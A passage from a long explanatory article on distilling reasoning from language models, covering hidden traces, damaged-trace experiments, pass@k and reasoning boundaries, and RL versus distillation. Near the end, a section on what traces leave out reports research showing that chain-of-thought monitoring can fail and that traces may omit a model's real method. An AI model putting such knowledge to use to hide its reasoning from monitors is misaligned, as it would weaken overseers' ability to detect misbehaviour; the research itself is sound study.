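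The scores correspond to 402 and 359 tasks solved out of 500. Luck on individual tasks can't explain a difference of 43, although two training runs can also differ by chance. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found the same ordering in an experiment on coding and defensive security work. Both companies had an interest in the result because they were defending restrictions on what their customers can see or do.

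The 71.8% is at least as important as the gap. A student that never saw the full traces still solved more than seven tasks in ten, so hiding the traces did not keep it from becoming a capable programmer. How much of that ability came from the summaries depends on how good the student was beforehand. 许's article neither identifies the student nor gives its earlier score, and the possible answers are far apart:

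| If the student started at | Gain from summaries | Gain from full traces | Share of the gain that summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41.8 points | 50.4 points | 83% |
| 60% | 11.8 points | 20.4 points | 58% |
| 70% | 1.8 points | 10.4 points | 17% |

Anthropic's student could plausibly have started near 70%. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) measured Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, at 69.3% on the same benchmark. If Anthropic's student was that good, it learned almost nothing from the summaries, and nearly all of its improvement came from the full traces. If it was weaker, it gained most of the skill without the full reasoning.

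We would also need to know how well a student does when it sees only the teacher's actions. Those actions show a good deal of skill, such as which file to open first, which test to run, and when to stop. If a student could reach 70% from actions alone, the summaries would contribute little.

### When summaries do as well

Kopiczko and colleagues did include students trained only on the teacher's actions. The students were versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, that could already reason well about single questions but were poor at long tasks. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, whose full traces are open. Some students were trained on its full reasoning and actions, some on its actions only, and some on its actions with a summary of at most two sentences before each action. Besides SWE-bench Verified, the researchers used AppWorld, where a model has to operate everyday apps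 on a user's behalf.

Before training, the 4B model completed 7.3% of AppWorld tasks and 2.7% of SWE-bench tasks, while the 32B model completed 11.5% and 5.8%. The table lists the results after training next to Griot and colleagues' results for the Qwen teacher and the milder rewrite.

| Experiment | Student | Test | No reasoning | Shortened reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griot and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Mixed questions | 39.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
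| Griot and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed questions | 59.0% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Griot and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Mixed questions | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 17.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | AppWorld | 25.4% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 5.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 14.3% | 21.7% | 21.1% |

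The 32B student did about equally well with summaries and full traces, as the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The 4B student scored 15.1% on SWE-bench after training on summaries, but training on full traces was barely better than no training. The student trained on full traces stayed within its token budget more often than the one trained on summaries, so it didn't fail simply because it ran out of tokens. Kopiczko and colleagues point to earlier evidence that small models learn poorly from the traces of strong reasoners.

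They then switched to a teacher whose reasoning traces are hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and trained on nearly 3,000 of its successful attempts at software tasks. Training on the actions alone raised the 4B student from 2.7% to 18.0% on SWE-bench and the 32B student from 5.8% to 27.8%. Adding the reasoning summaries that OpenAI shows to users raised the scores by another seven to ten points, to 27.8% and 35.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the teacher's actions. These were single training runs, and both students remained far below the teacher's 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that reconstructed reasoning is also useful as training data.

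Full traces gave better results every time for Griot and colleagues but not for Kopiczko and colleagues, most likely because of what the students did at test time. Griot and colleagues put the shortened trace where the student's own reasoning would go, so the student learned to write reasoning that was three to 19 times shorter. A model that writes less before answering usually gets fewer hard questions right, whatever it has learned. Even gpt-oss-20B, which could already reason at length, scored 77.6% after training on shortened traces from gpt-oss-120B and 84.4% after training on full ones. Kopiczko and colleagues placed the summary outside the student's reasoning, so the student kept reasoning in its own way and at its own length, and mainly learned the teacher's choices of what to do next.

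Anthropic's 8.6-point gap may have arisen because the summaries left out steps that the student needed, or because they trained it to think too little before acting. In the second case, a short round of RL might restore the longer reasoning and shrink the advantage of full traces. OpenAI's students did go through some RL after fine-tuning, and those trained on exact traces still did better.

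## Does the student learn the reasoning itself or only its form?

If students learn more from full traces than from answers alone, some feature of the traces must be responsible. Researchers look for it by damaging one feature at a time and measuring how much less the student learns. In these experiments, "form" can mean the surface of the text (its length, its tone, and words like "Wait" and "Alternatively") or the order of the argument, in which each step uses the result of an earlier one. A student could copy the surface without reasoning any better, much as the 2023 copies of ChatGPT did. But a student that learned to put steps in a useful order would have learned a good part of reasoning, even if it learned no new mathematics.

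### Traces with wrong numbers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that the order of the steps in a reasoning trace matters far more than what each step contains. They collected 4,618 maths traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Its average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then trained fresh copies of the same model on damaged versions of the traces, and one copy on an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer.

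| Training traces | Average score | Share of the 9.6-point gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | – |
| Correct | 66.3% | 100% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% | 67% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% | 78% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% | 55% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% | None |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 66% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 58% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 5% |
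| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | None |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | None |

The students trained on shuffled traces wrote longer replies than the student trained on correct ones and used more words typical of reasoning. Over 92% of their replies opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. They had thoroughly learned the style of reasoning, but at the heaviest levels of shuffling this barely improved their performance. This is good evidence that the student trained on correct traces had learned more than style.

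The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. Li, Cao and colleagues report that training on wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points, but that is a third of the student's total gain. The figure is also uncertain, because 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from AIME 2024, where the student solved nine of 30 problems instead of 12. The evidence that shuffling the traces does harm is much stronger. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the score fell from 89.2% with correct traces to 81.8% with fully shuffled ones, a difference of 37 problems.

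The traces with damaged content also kept most of it intact. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain dozens of correct steps before the mistake. One with 70% of its digits replaced still shows which method the teacher chose and how it rearranged the algebra. When the researchers replaced every digit, the student's score fell to 2.7%, presumably because it had learned to write numbers unrelated to the problem. Shuffling the steps damages the content too, since they no longer form an argument when a conclusion comes before its premises. The experiment therefore compares the effect of damaging small details with the effect of damaging logical order, which is at least as much a part of the reasoning as of its form.

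Training on correct mathematics in the wrong form can even make a model worse. The same model's average score fell to 43.8%, well below its score before training, when it trained on short worked solutions from a public collection. These solutions came from a different source, so length was not the only difference.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, gave their students traces that belonged to a different problem altogether. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The teacher was not a language model but A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the cell n with the lowest value of

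f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. A cell three moves from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The trace lists each cell that the algorithm considers or finishes with, along with these costs. A program can therefore check whether a trace is a valid run of A\*, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary prose.

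The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from random weights on 500,000 mazes. One network was trained on each maze with its correct path. Another was also given the correct trace. A third was given a trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the given maze. The researchers later repeated the comparison with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-8B, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in plain English. The table shows the share of new mazes for which each student found a legal path to the goal.

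| Student | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Trained from scratch | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Trained from scratch | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same type as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
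| Qwen3-8B | Caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The small network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it found a path 83.3% of the time. It must have found the path internally, since the trace it wrote described a search of some other maze. In a second set of networks, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, those given swapped traces did much better than those given correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). They also did better when the researchers repeated the training from different random weights (86.8% against 64.9%).

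One possible reason irrelevant text helps is that every token, whatever it is, gives the network another round of computation before it has to commit to a path. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that such text could work like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely without meaning anything to a reader. Consistency also seems to matter. As they swapped a larger share of the traces in a training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered.

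The paper describes the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, but the pattern is different. Swapped traces were no better for Qwen3-8B than no traces, and correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze in the test. On mazes with long corridors, the model scored 21 points higher when trained with correct traces than when trained on paths alone. The content of the traces therefore did matter for Qwen3-8B. These results are more relevant than the others because distillation normally starts from a pretrained model like this one, but they are also harder to interpret because Qwen3-8B may have been trained on mazes before the experiment.

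### Readable traces that taught very little

Attempts to make a teacher's traces useless for distillation provide more evidence. Researchers alter the text but keep the right answer, so their experiments also test what the student was relying on. Some are poor tests because the alteration ruins the text, and students predictably learn little from it. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that an earlier method could produce traces with meaningless tokens or sudden switches of language before a correct final answer.

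The traces that Ma and colleagues altered stayed readable. They had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher in dense, formal, technical language. For example, "half of 48 is 24" might become "the initial cardinality, scaled by a factor of one half, yields 24". An AI judge rated the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.01 for the originals, and 3.73 for ease of reading, compared with 3.96. The large model also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, so slightly more of the rewritten traces ended in the right answer. Ma and colleagues then trained three small student models on the original traces, the rewritten ones, or the answers alone, and tested them on GSM8K, a school maths test.

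| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Compared with bare answers, the rewritten traces gave the students only 6% to 11% of the advantage that the original traces gave. On harder competition problems, the Qwen student's score fell from 44.2% to 13.7%.

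Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that the obscure wording didn't cause the loss. When they told the teacher to write in that language from the start, students scored within three points of those trained on ordinary traces. But the teacher, a small model, may have only partly followed the instruction. Another possibility is that the model rewriting the solutions may well have left out false starts, checks and small steps of arithmetic, which a weak student needs when it solves a problem itself. Griot and colleagues found that students learned less from shortened traces than from full ones, although the loss was far smaller than the one Ma and colleagues found. The judge's scores can't show whether such steps were lost, because a polished summary of an argument can seem as coherent as the argument itself.

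Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, deleted sentences instead of rewriting them. They looked for "thought anchors", the sentences that the rest of a trace depends on most, by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Some of a model's attention is repeatedly directed at the same few sentences, and those sentences scored highest. The researchers removed five to 30 sentences from each trace, starting with those that expressed doubt, made a plan or checked a result. They kept the set-up of the problem and the final answer.

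Student accuracy generally fell further as the researchers deleted more from the traces, but deleting sentences at random did much less damage. However, deletions made no difference on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, or for the smallest Llama student on competition maths, which did badly even with intact traces.

The altered text remained readable only when few sentences were deleted. An AI judge gave intact competition-maths traces 4.62 out of 5. The score fell to 4.34 with five sentences missing, 4.05 with ten (about a fifth of the average trace) and 2.56 with 30. School-level problems have shorter traces, and their score fell from 4.89 to 3.12 after ten deletions and to 1.73 after fifteen, so students may have learned less simply because the text had become hard to read.

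This experiment shows that small changes to a trace can matter. But sentences of doubt and planning contain few calculations, so the experiment is better evidence for the importance of structure than of content.

### Do the findings conflict?

Li, Cao and colleagues removed words like "wait" and lost a third of the benefit, while Hartman and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt or planning were especially valuable. These results are compatible if the decision matters more than the word that introduces it. For example, "Let me count the odd cases instead" changes the method whether or not it starts with "wait".

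The studies disagree more about whether a student needs correct content, and differences between the students may explain much of this disagreement. The 32-billion-parameter model that tolerated wrong digits already solved 84.8% of the problems on one benchmark before it saw any traces. It probably needed little help with arithmetic, and it learned from the traces to work at length, check its work and change course. *s1* and *LIMO* made this argument for using very few examples. The students that learned little from rewritten traces had only one to three billion parameters.

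Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from the wrong-numbers study itself. Li, Cao and colleagues also trained eight different students on 17,000 undamaged traces from DeepSeek-R1, and seven improved noticeably, though not equally. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems on an olympiad benchmark even with eight attempts at each, and training on correct traces barely helped it there. In general, the students that gained most from traces had already gained most from extra attempts. Adjusting fewer than 5% of the 32B model's parameters also worked about as well as adjusting all of them, which is easier to explain if the model could already do the mathematics.

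Hartman and colleagues compared how strongly the teacher and a Llama student attended to each sentence of the teacher's maths traces. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it. They take this as a sign that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors, but the two rankings were already similar before distillation.

An experiment's results also depend on the amount of data. A model can't learn much mathematics from a few thousand traces, so a study of that size is likely to show that the student's improvement comes mostly from the form of the traces. A network trained on 500,000 mazes can learn a new skill from the correct paths.

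Ma and colleagues found that the rewritten traces also made two stronger students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worse. This fits badly with the idea that a capable student needs only the form, because the traces were readable and reached the right answers.

The most likely reason is that fine-tuning changes how a student works on every problem, including those it could solve before. At test time, the student writes the way it was trained to, and if it can't calculate well that way, its earlier skill is of little use. This would also explain why Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost so much of its score when trained on short solutions, and nearly all of it when trained on random digits. The model had probably not forgotten its mathematics. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the damaged students on a few hundred ordinary traces and seeing how quickly their scores recovered.

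On this reading, the student mostly learns a way of working, which helps if the steps are in order and small enough for it to carry out. The specific content of a trace matters more when the student can't supply that content itself. A model that is good at maths can redo a sum that the trace got wrong, but it can't correct an arbitrary fact, such as an undocumented detail of a program's behaviour.

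### What a trace leaves out

Even an undamaged trace may not record how the teacher reached its answer. A language model runs its whole network again for each new token, and the text so far carries the work from one run to the next. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore describes a trace as a store of intermediate results. The model can use these results even if the trace doesn't make sense as an explanation in English.

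If the teacher solves 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, the student can copy the method. If the teacher does the whole multiplication internally and writes only 408, the student can copy only the result. The teacher might also write exactly the same three steps because solutions in its training data looked like that, but arrive at 408 in some other way.

The maze experiments could measure this gap because a program could check every trace. When the network trained on correct traces for mazes with randomly placed walls found a correct path, its trace was valid 81.1% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained that network further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. Its success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell to 43.4%. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from similar rewards,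 which do little to keep a trace accurate.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same research group, argues against treating these tokens as a record of thinking. The maze results alone don't justify dismissing the traces of large models, because they come from small networks writing in an artificial notation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's trace, or chain of thought, can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. The traces of large models must therefore contain real information about what produced their behaviour, even if they leave much out.

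A model can also depend on its reasoning trace without revealing its method there. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes how much a model needs the trace to do a task from whether a reader can tell from it which steps the model took. A student trained on a trace can therefore miss part of the teacher's method, even if the teacher needed that trace to do the task.

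Traces may omit more as teachers improve. OpenAI says researchers there and elsewhere worry that changes in training, or larger models, could make traces less informative about what a model is doing. A teacher that did more of its work internally could skip steps that a student would need to see. The student might still learn to do the missing work internally. The networks with swapped traces did so when they learned to find paths that their traces never described, but they had half a million solved mazes of the same kind to learn from.

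## Does copying let a student solve problems it could not solve before?

A student that scores higher after distillation may have gained a new ability, or it may use an old one more reliably. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on a problem from one in twenty attempts to nineteen in twenty. Its score would improve a great deal, but it could already solve the problem before training. The difference matters in security work, where an attacker can run a model many times and keep an attempt that succeeds.

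### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Take 100 problems and two students. Student A solves 60 of them with probability 0.9 each and never solves the rest. Student B solves 90 with probability 0.4 each and never solves the rest.

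| Attempts (k) | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 59.9% | 70.6% |
| 64 | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Student A is better for anyone who wants a right answer first time, but Student B can solve half as many problems again.

Researchers don't know p in practice, so they draw n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. For example, one success in 128 attempts gives a problem an estimated pass@64 of 0.5, because half of all selections of 64 attempts include the success.

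The score at large k approximates the reasoning boundary, the hardest problems a model can solve when given many attempts. The measured boundary depends partly on how many attempts the test allows. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 99% chance of failing every attempt in a test that allows 128. A student that seems to solve new problems after copying may therefore have been able to solve them before, but very rarely. For most practical purposes, making those successes common is just as important as gaining a new ability.

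Lucky guesses are another difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. At large k, researchers have to read the model's working or use tasks that are hard to solve by luck, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

### RL and the limits of the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RL gives a model new abilities. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL on problems with checkable answers. The RL versions did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them in maths, programming and problems with pictures when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

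The pattern grew stronger as training went on. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 maths problems that it had not trained on.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but it could no longer solve about 43 problems that it could previously solve with enough attempts. On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another project had trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

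Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so luck doesn't explain the base models' results. They concluded that current RL makes a model choose good lines of reasoning more often, but only from those the base model could already produce. They left open whether much longer training would change this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do when training follows a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum.

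Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts they tested. They took this as evidence that a student can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher.

This was a single comparison, and there are other explanations. A student that reasons at length can try several solutions within one attempt, so two models given the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of computing. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models got a smaller share of their individual solutions right than base models did, but reached higher pass@1 because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, in each attempt.

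DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples may also have taught the student new mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried to separate the effect of new knowledge from that of copied reasoning by training another student on reasoning meant to contain no knowledge that the base model lacked. That student became more accurate, but the boundary of what it could solve didn't move. The paper concludes that distillation widens this boundary only when it adds new knowledge.

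### Distillation and RL on the same questions

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined why some studies favour RL and others favour distillation. It found that RL improves single-attempt performance more, while distillation widens the reasoning boundary more efficiently.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with several families of small open models. They trained copies of each base model on the same maths questions, using either RL or one worked solution per question from a teacher. The teacher was usually a 14B Qwen model that had been trained with RL. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy on three maths benchmarks, two of which draw on the same collection of competition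 problems.

| Base model | Before | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | Not tested |

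RL beat distillation for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B), the researchers drew 256 attempts at each question and calculated pass@k up to k = 128. RL did better on single attempts, but distillation did better when k was large. Distillation followed by RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy and sometimes a higher pass@k. It scored six or seven points higher than RL alone for the Gemma model and the smaller Llama, but only about one point or less higher for the Qwen models.

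Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the exception, often answers a question by writing a Python program and then making up its output. This sometimes produces the right answer, so RL reinforced the habit. The teacher's solutions contained no such programs, so distillation removed it. Yue and colleagues used the same base model in their comparison, so part of the advantage they found for distillation may come from removing this habit.

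DeepSeek found the opposite ranking for single attempts, with its distilled 32B model beating the version trained with RL, and *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) treats distillation as the better method for small models generally. The ranking seems to depend on the quality of the teacher and of the RL run. On Javaheri and colleagues' benchmarks, a 32B Qwen model from a strong RL project averaged 93.6%, DeepSeek's distilled model 91.4%, and a 32B model from a weaker RL project 85.1%. These tests cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, which penalises students that have learned to reason at length. When the researchers replaced the teacher with Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length, a 7B student's score fell from 80.1% to 54.4%, quite possibly because of the cutoff.

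### Why copying spreads probability and RL concentrates it

Both papers explain the pattern by what each kind of training penalises. For a given problem, let T(y) be the probability that the teacher writes solution y, and S(y) the probability that the student does. Forward and reverse KL, the two objectives that Tang and Yang compared, measure the mismatch in different ways:

forward KL = Σ T(y) ln [T(y) / S(y)]

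reverse KL = Σ S(y) ln [S(y) / T(y)]

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but a small student may not be able to. Suppose a problem has two valid methods, A and B, and the teacher uses each 49.5% of the time and makes an error the other 1%. One imperfect student tries both methods and often mixes them up. Another almost always uses method A.

| Student | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
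|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the student for giving little probability to anything the teacher often does, so it favours the broad student. Researchers call this mode-covering training. Reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, favours the narrow student because it mainly penalises writing things the teacher wouldn't.

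On this problem, the narrow student is right 99% of the time and the broad student 60%. Now suppose only method B works on another problem, and each student chooses methods with the same probabilities as before. In ten attempts, the broad student has a 97% chance of using method B at least once, compared with 10% for the narrow student. So the broad student has a lower pass@1 but a wider boundary.

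Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's sampled text is mode-covering, meaning that it pushes the student to give some probability to every kind of answer the teacher gives. Javaheri and colleagues prove that, on average, it changes the student in the same direction as minimising forward KL, provided the text is sampled from the teacher's unaltered probabilities. RL with a checker has no teacher, but they show that a version with a bonus for variety is equivalent to minimising reverse KL towards an imaginary teacher that strongly favours correct answers. Such training does little to preserve a second method once the first one works. Javaheri and colleagues describe the link from this theory to the pass@k results as speculative.

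The theory helps explain why developers use distillation before RL. DeepSeek's RL compares the rewards of 16 attempts at each question, so a model learns nothing when all 16 fail, because every reward is the same. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 81%, and RL can then raise the success rate further.

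### Students that are too small for the lesson

Copying may not widen the range of problems a student can solve, because a weak student may fail to learn from a strong teacher's solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. Some solutions were long traces from a reasoning model (QwQ-32B-Preview), and others were short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks.

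| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |

Students with up to three billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better with long traces. The evidence that a large teacher is itself a problem is weaker. The 0.5B student scored 3.5 points higher with a 3B teacher than with a 72B teacher, and the 1B student scored 1.9 points higher. The difference was under a point for the 1.5B student, and students of 3B or more did at least as well with the large teacher.

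Small models may struggle with long traces partly because they lack relevant knowledge. A 1.5B model that specialised in maths had much less trouble with them than a general model of the same size. Mixing long traces with short solutions also helped. The 3B Qwen student scored 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than when trained on either kind alone. All of these students saw only a few thousand problems, so the results don't rule out that a small model could learn from long traces with far more data.

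Gains can also disappear on unfamiliar tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on recalling facts, including medical ones. It did worse than a comparable reasoning model throughout, and in several cases worse than its own base model. In some traces it wrote "Wait" and appeared to reconsider, but kept its first guess. The 2023 studies described the same imitation of style, which here occurred in a model whose maths skills had improved enormously. Gains were similarly narrow in the OpenThoughts experiments, where training on maths traces lowered a student's coding score.

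### When the teacher grades the student's own attempts

Some of these failures may arise because the student trains only on the teacher's text. On-policy distillation, which Tang and Yang used in their experiments, avoids this by having the teacher score every token of the student's own answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes distillation a form of RL in which the reward comes from the teacher instead of a checker.

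*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) uses a common version, in which the reward for each token is

ln (teacher's probability / student's probability)

limited to between −1 and 1. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.5, the reward is ln(2.5), or 0.92. If the teacher would have given it only 0.05, the reward is ln(0.25), or −1.39, which the limit raises to −1. A correct final answer earns nothing extra. Averaged over the student's own writing, and leaving the limit aside, this pushes down reverse KL, so it should mostly sharpen skills the student already has.

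The experiment largely supports this. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were smaller Qwen3 models that either answered directly or reasoned at length first. The table shows averages over three maths benchmarks before and after training. "Many" means 32 or 48 attempts.

| Student | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7% → 54.9% | 73.6% → 79.1% |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4% → 44.0% | 64.6% → 72.5% |
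| 0.6B, direct | 4.8% → 32.8% | 51.2% → 59.3% |
| 4B, long reasoning | 53.2% → 65.1% | 76.8% → 85.5% |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 35.8% → 39.2% | 66.4% → 62.8% |
| 0.6B, long reasoning | 23.8% → 29.4% | 59.1% → 52.1% |

Problems that a student had never solved before training contributed at most an eighth of its improvement on single attempts. The paper also stresses that no student's single-attempt score after training exceeded its many-attempt score before training. That is a weak test of new ability, because a student could learn to solve many new problems and still score lower than that. Comparing many-attempt scores before and after training is a better test, and on it the 4B student made one large gain. It went from solving 40% of the problems at least once to solving 70% on AIME 2026, the hardest benchmark.

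The smaller students had trouble with long reasoning mostly because they did not finish. Early in training, they began to write until they hit the length limit, and the teacher's scores did not correct this. Along a typical trace of this kind, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Before training, the 4B student had reached a right answer in 52% of the traces it finished, compared with only 4% for the 0.6B student. Training kept the stops that followed right answers and removed most of the others, so the 0.6B student rarely stopped. In many of the unfinished traces, the student had already written the correct value but kept going.

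Other evidence is mixed on whether on-policy distillation lets a student solve new problems. Tang and Yang note that Qwen3's developers found it raised the share of maths problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64), while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not. Tang and Yang also cite studies in which the student before distillation matched or beat the distilled version when both had enough attempts.

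Their own experiment gives the clearest case of a student gaining a new skill. They invented 25 arithmetic-like operations, each defined by a table of random digits, so a model could only memorise them. The student learned 20 operations and practised chains, where each step uses the previous result. It could almost never solve branching calculations, which return to an earlier result after working out another one. A teacher that could do both then scored the student's attempts at branching problems. On branching patterns that neither model had trained on, accuracy averaged 79.1% across four students, compared with 0.7% when the teacher lacked the branching skill.

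The student could already perform every operation in these tests and learned only how to combine them. This seems to contradict the claim that distillation lets a student solve new problems only when it adds knowledge. Both findings can be true if a model trained on huge amounts of mathematics has already been trained on most ways of combining steps, whereas Tang and Yang's students had not previously been trained on the combination in these tests.

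A teacher can also score wrong answers above right ones. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied why distillation sometimes collapses, leaving students that are confidently wrong or can't correct themselves. They had large models score 16 attempts per question by smaller models from the same family. On maths questions, the large models scored a wrong attempt above a right one 22% to 39% of the time. On specialist knowledge questions, the figure for a 1.7B Qwen student was 60% with an 8B teacher and 66% with a 32B one, so the larger teacher didn't help.

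A teacher's compatibility with the student may matter more than its strength. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with broadly similar benchmark results, and the student learned more from the one whose reasoning already resembled its own. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 0.6B student got a more useful training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from larger models. On one benchmark, however, a 1.7B student got more from an 8B teacher.

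### How a student can pass its teacher

A student that only imitates its teacher usually performs somewhat worse than the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 7B base model on solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model. The student scored 80.4% and the teacher 82.2%.

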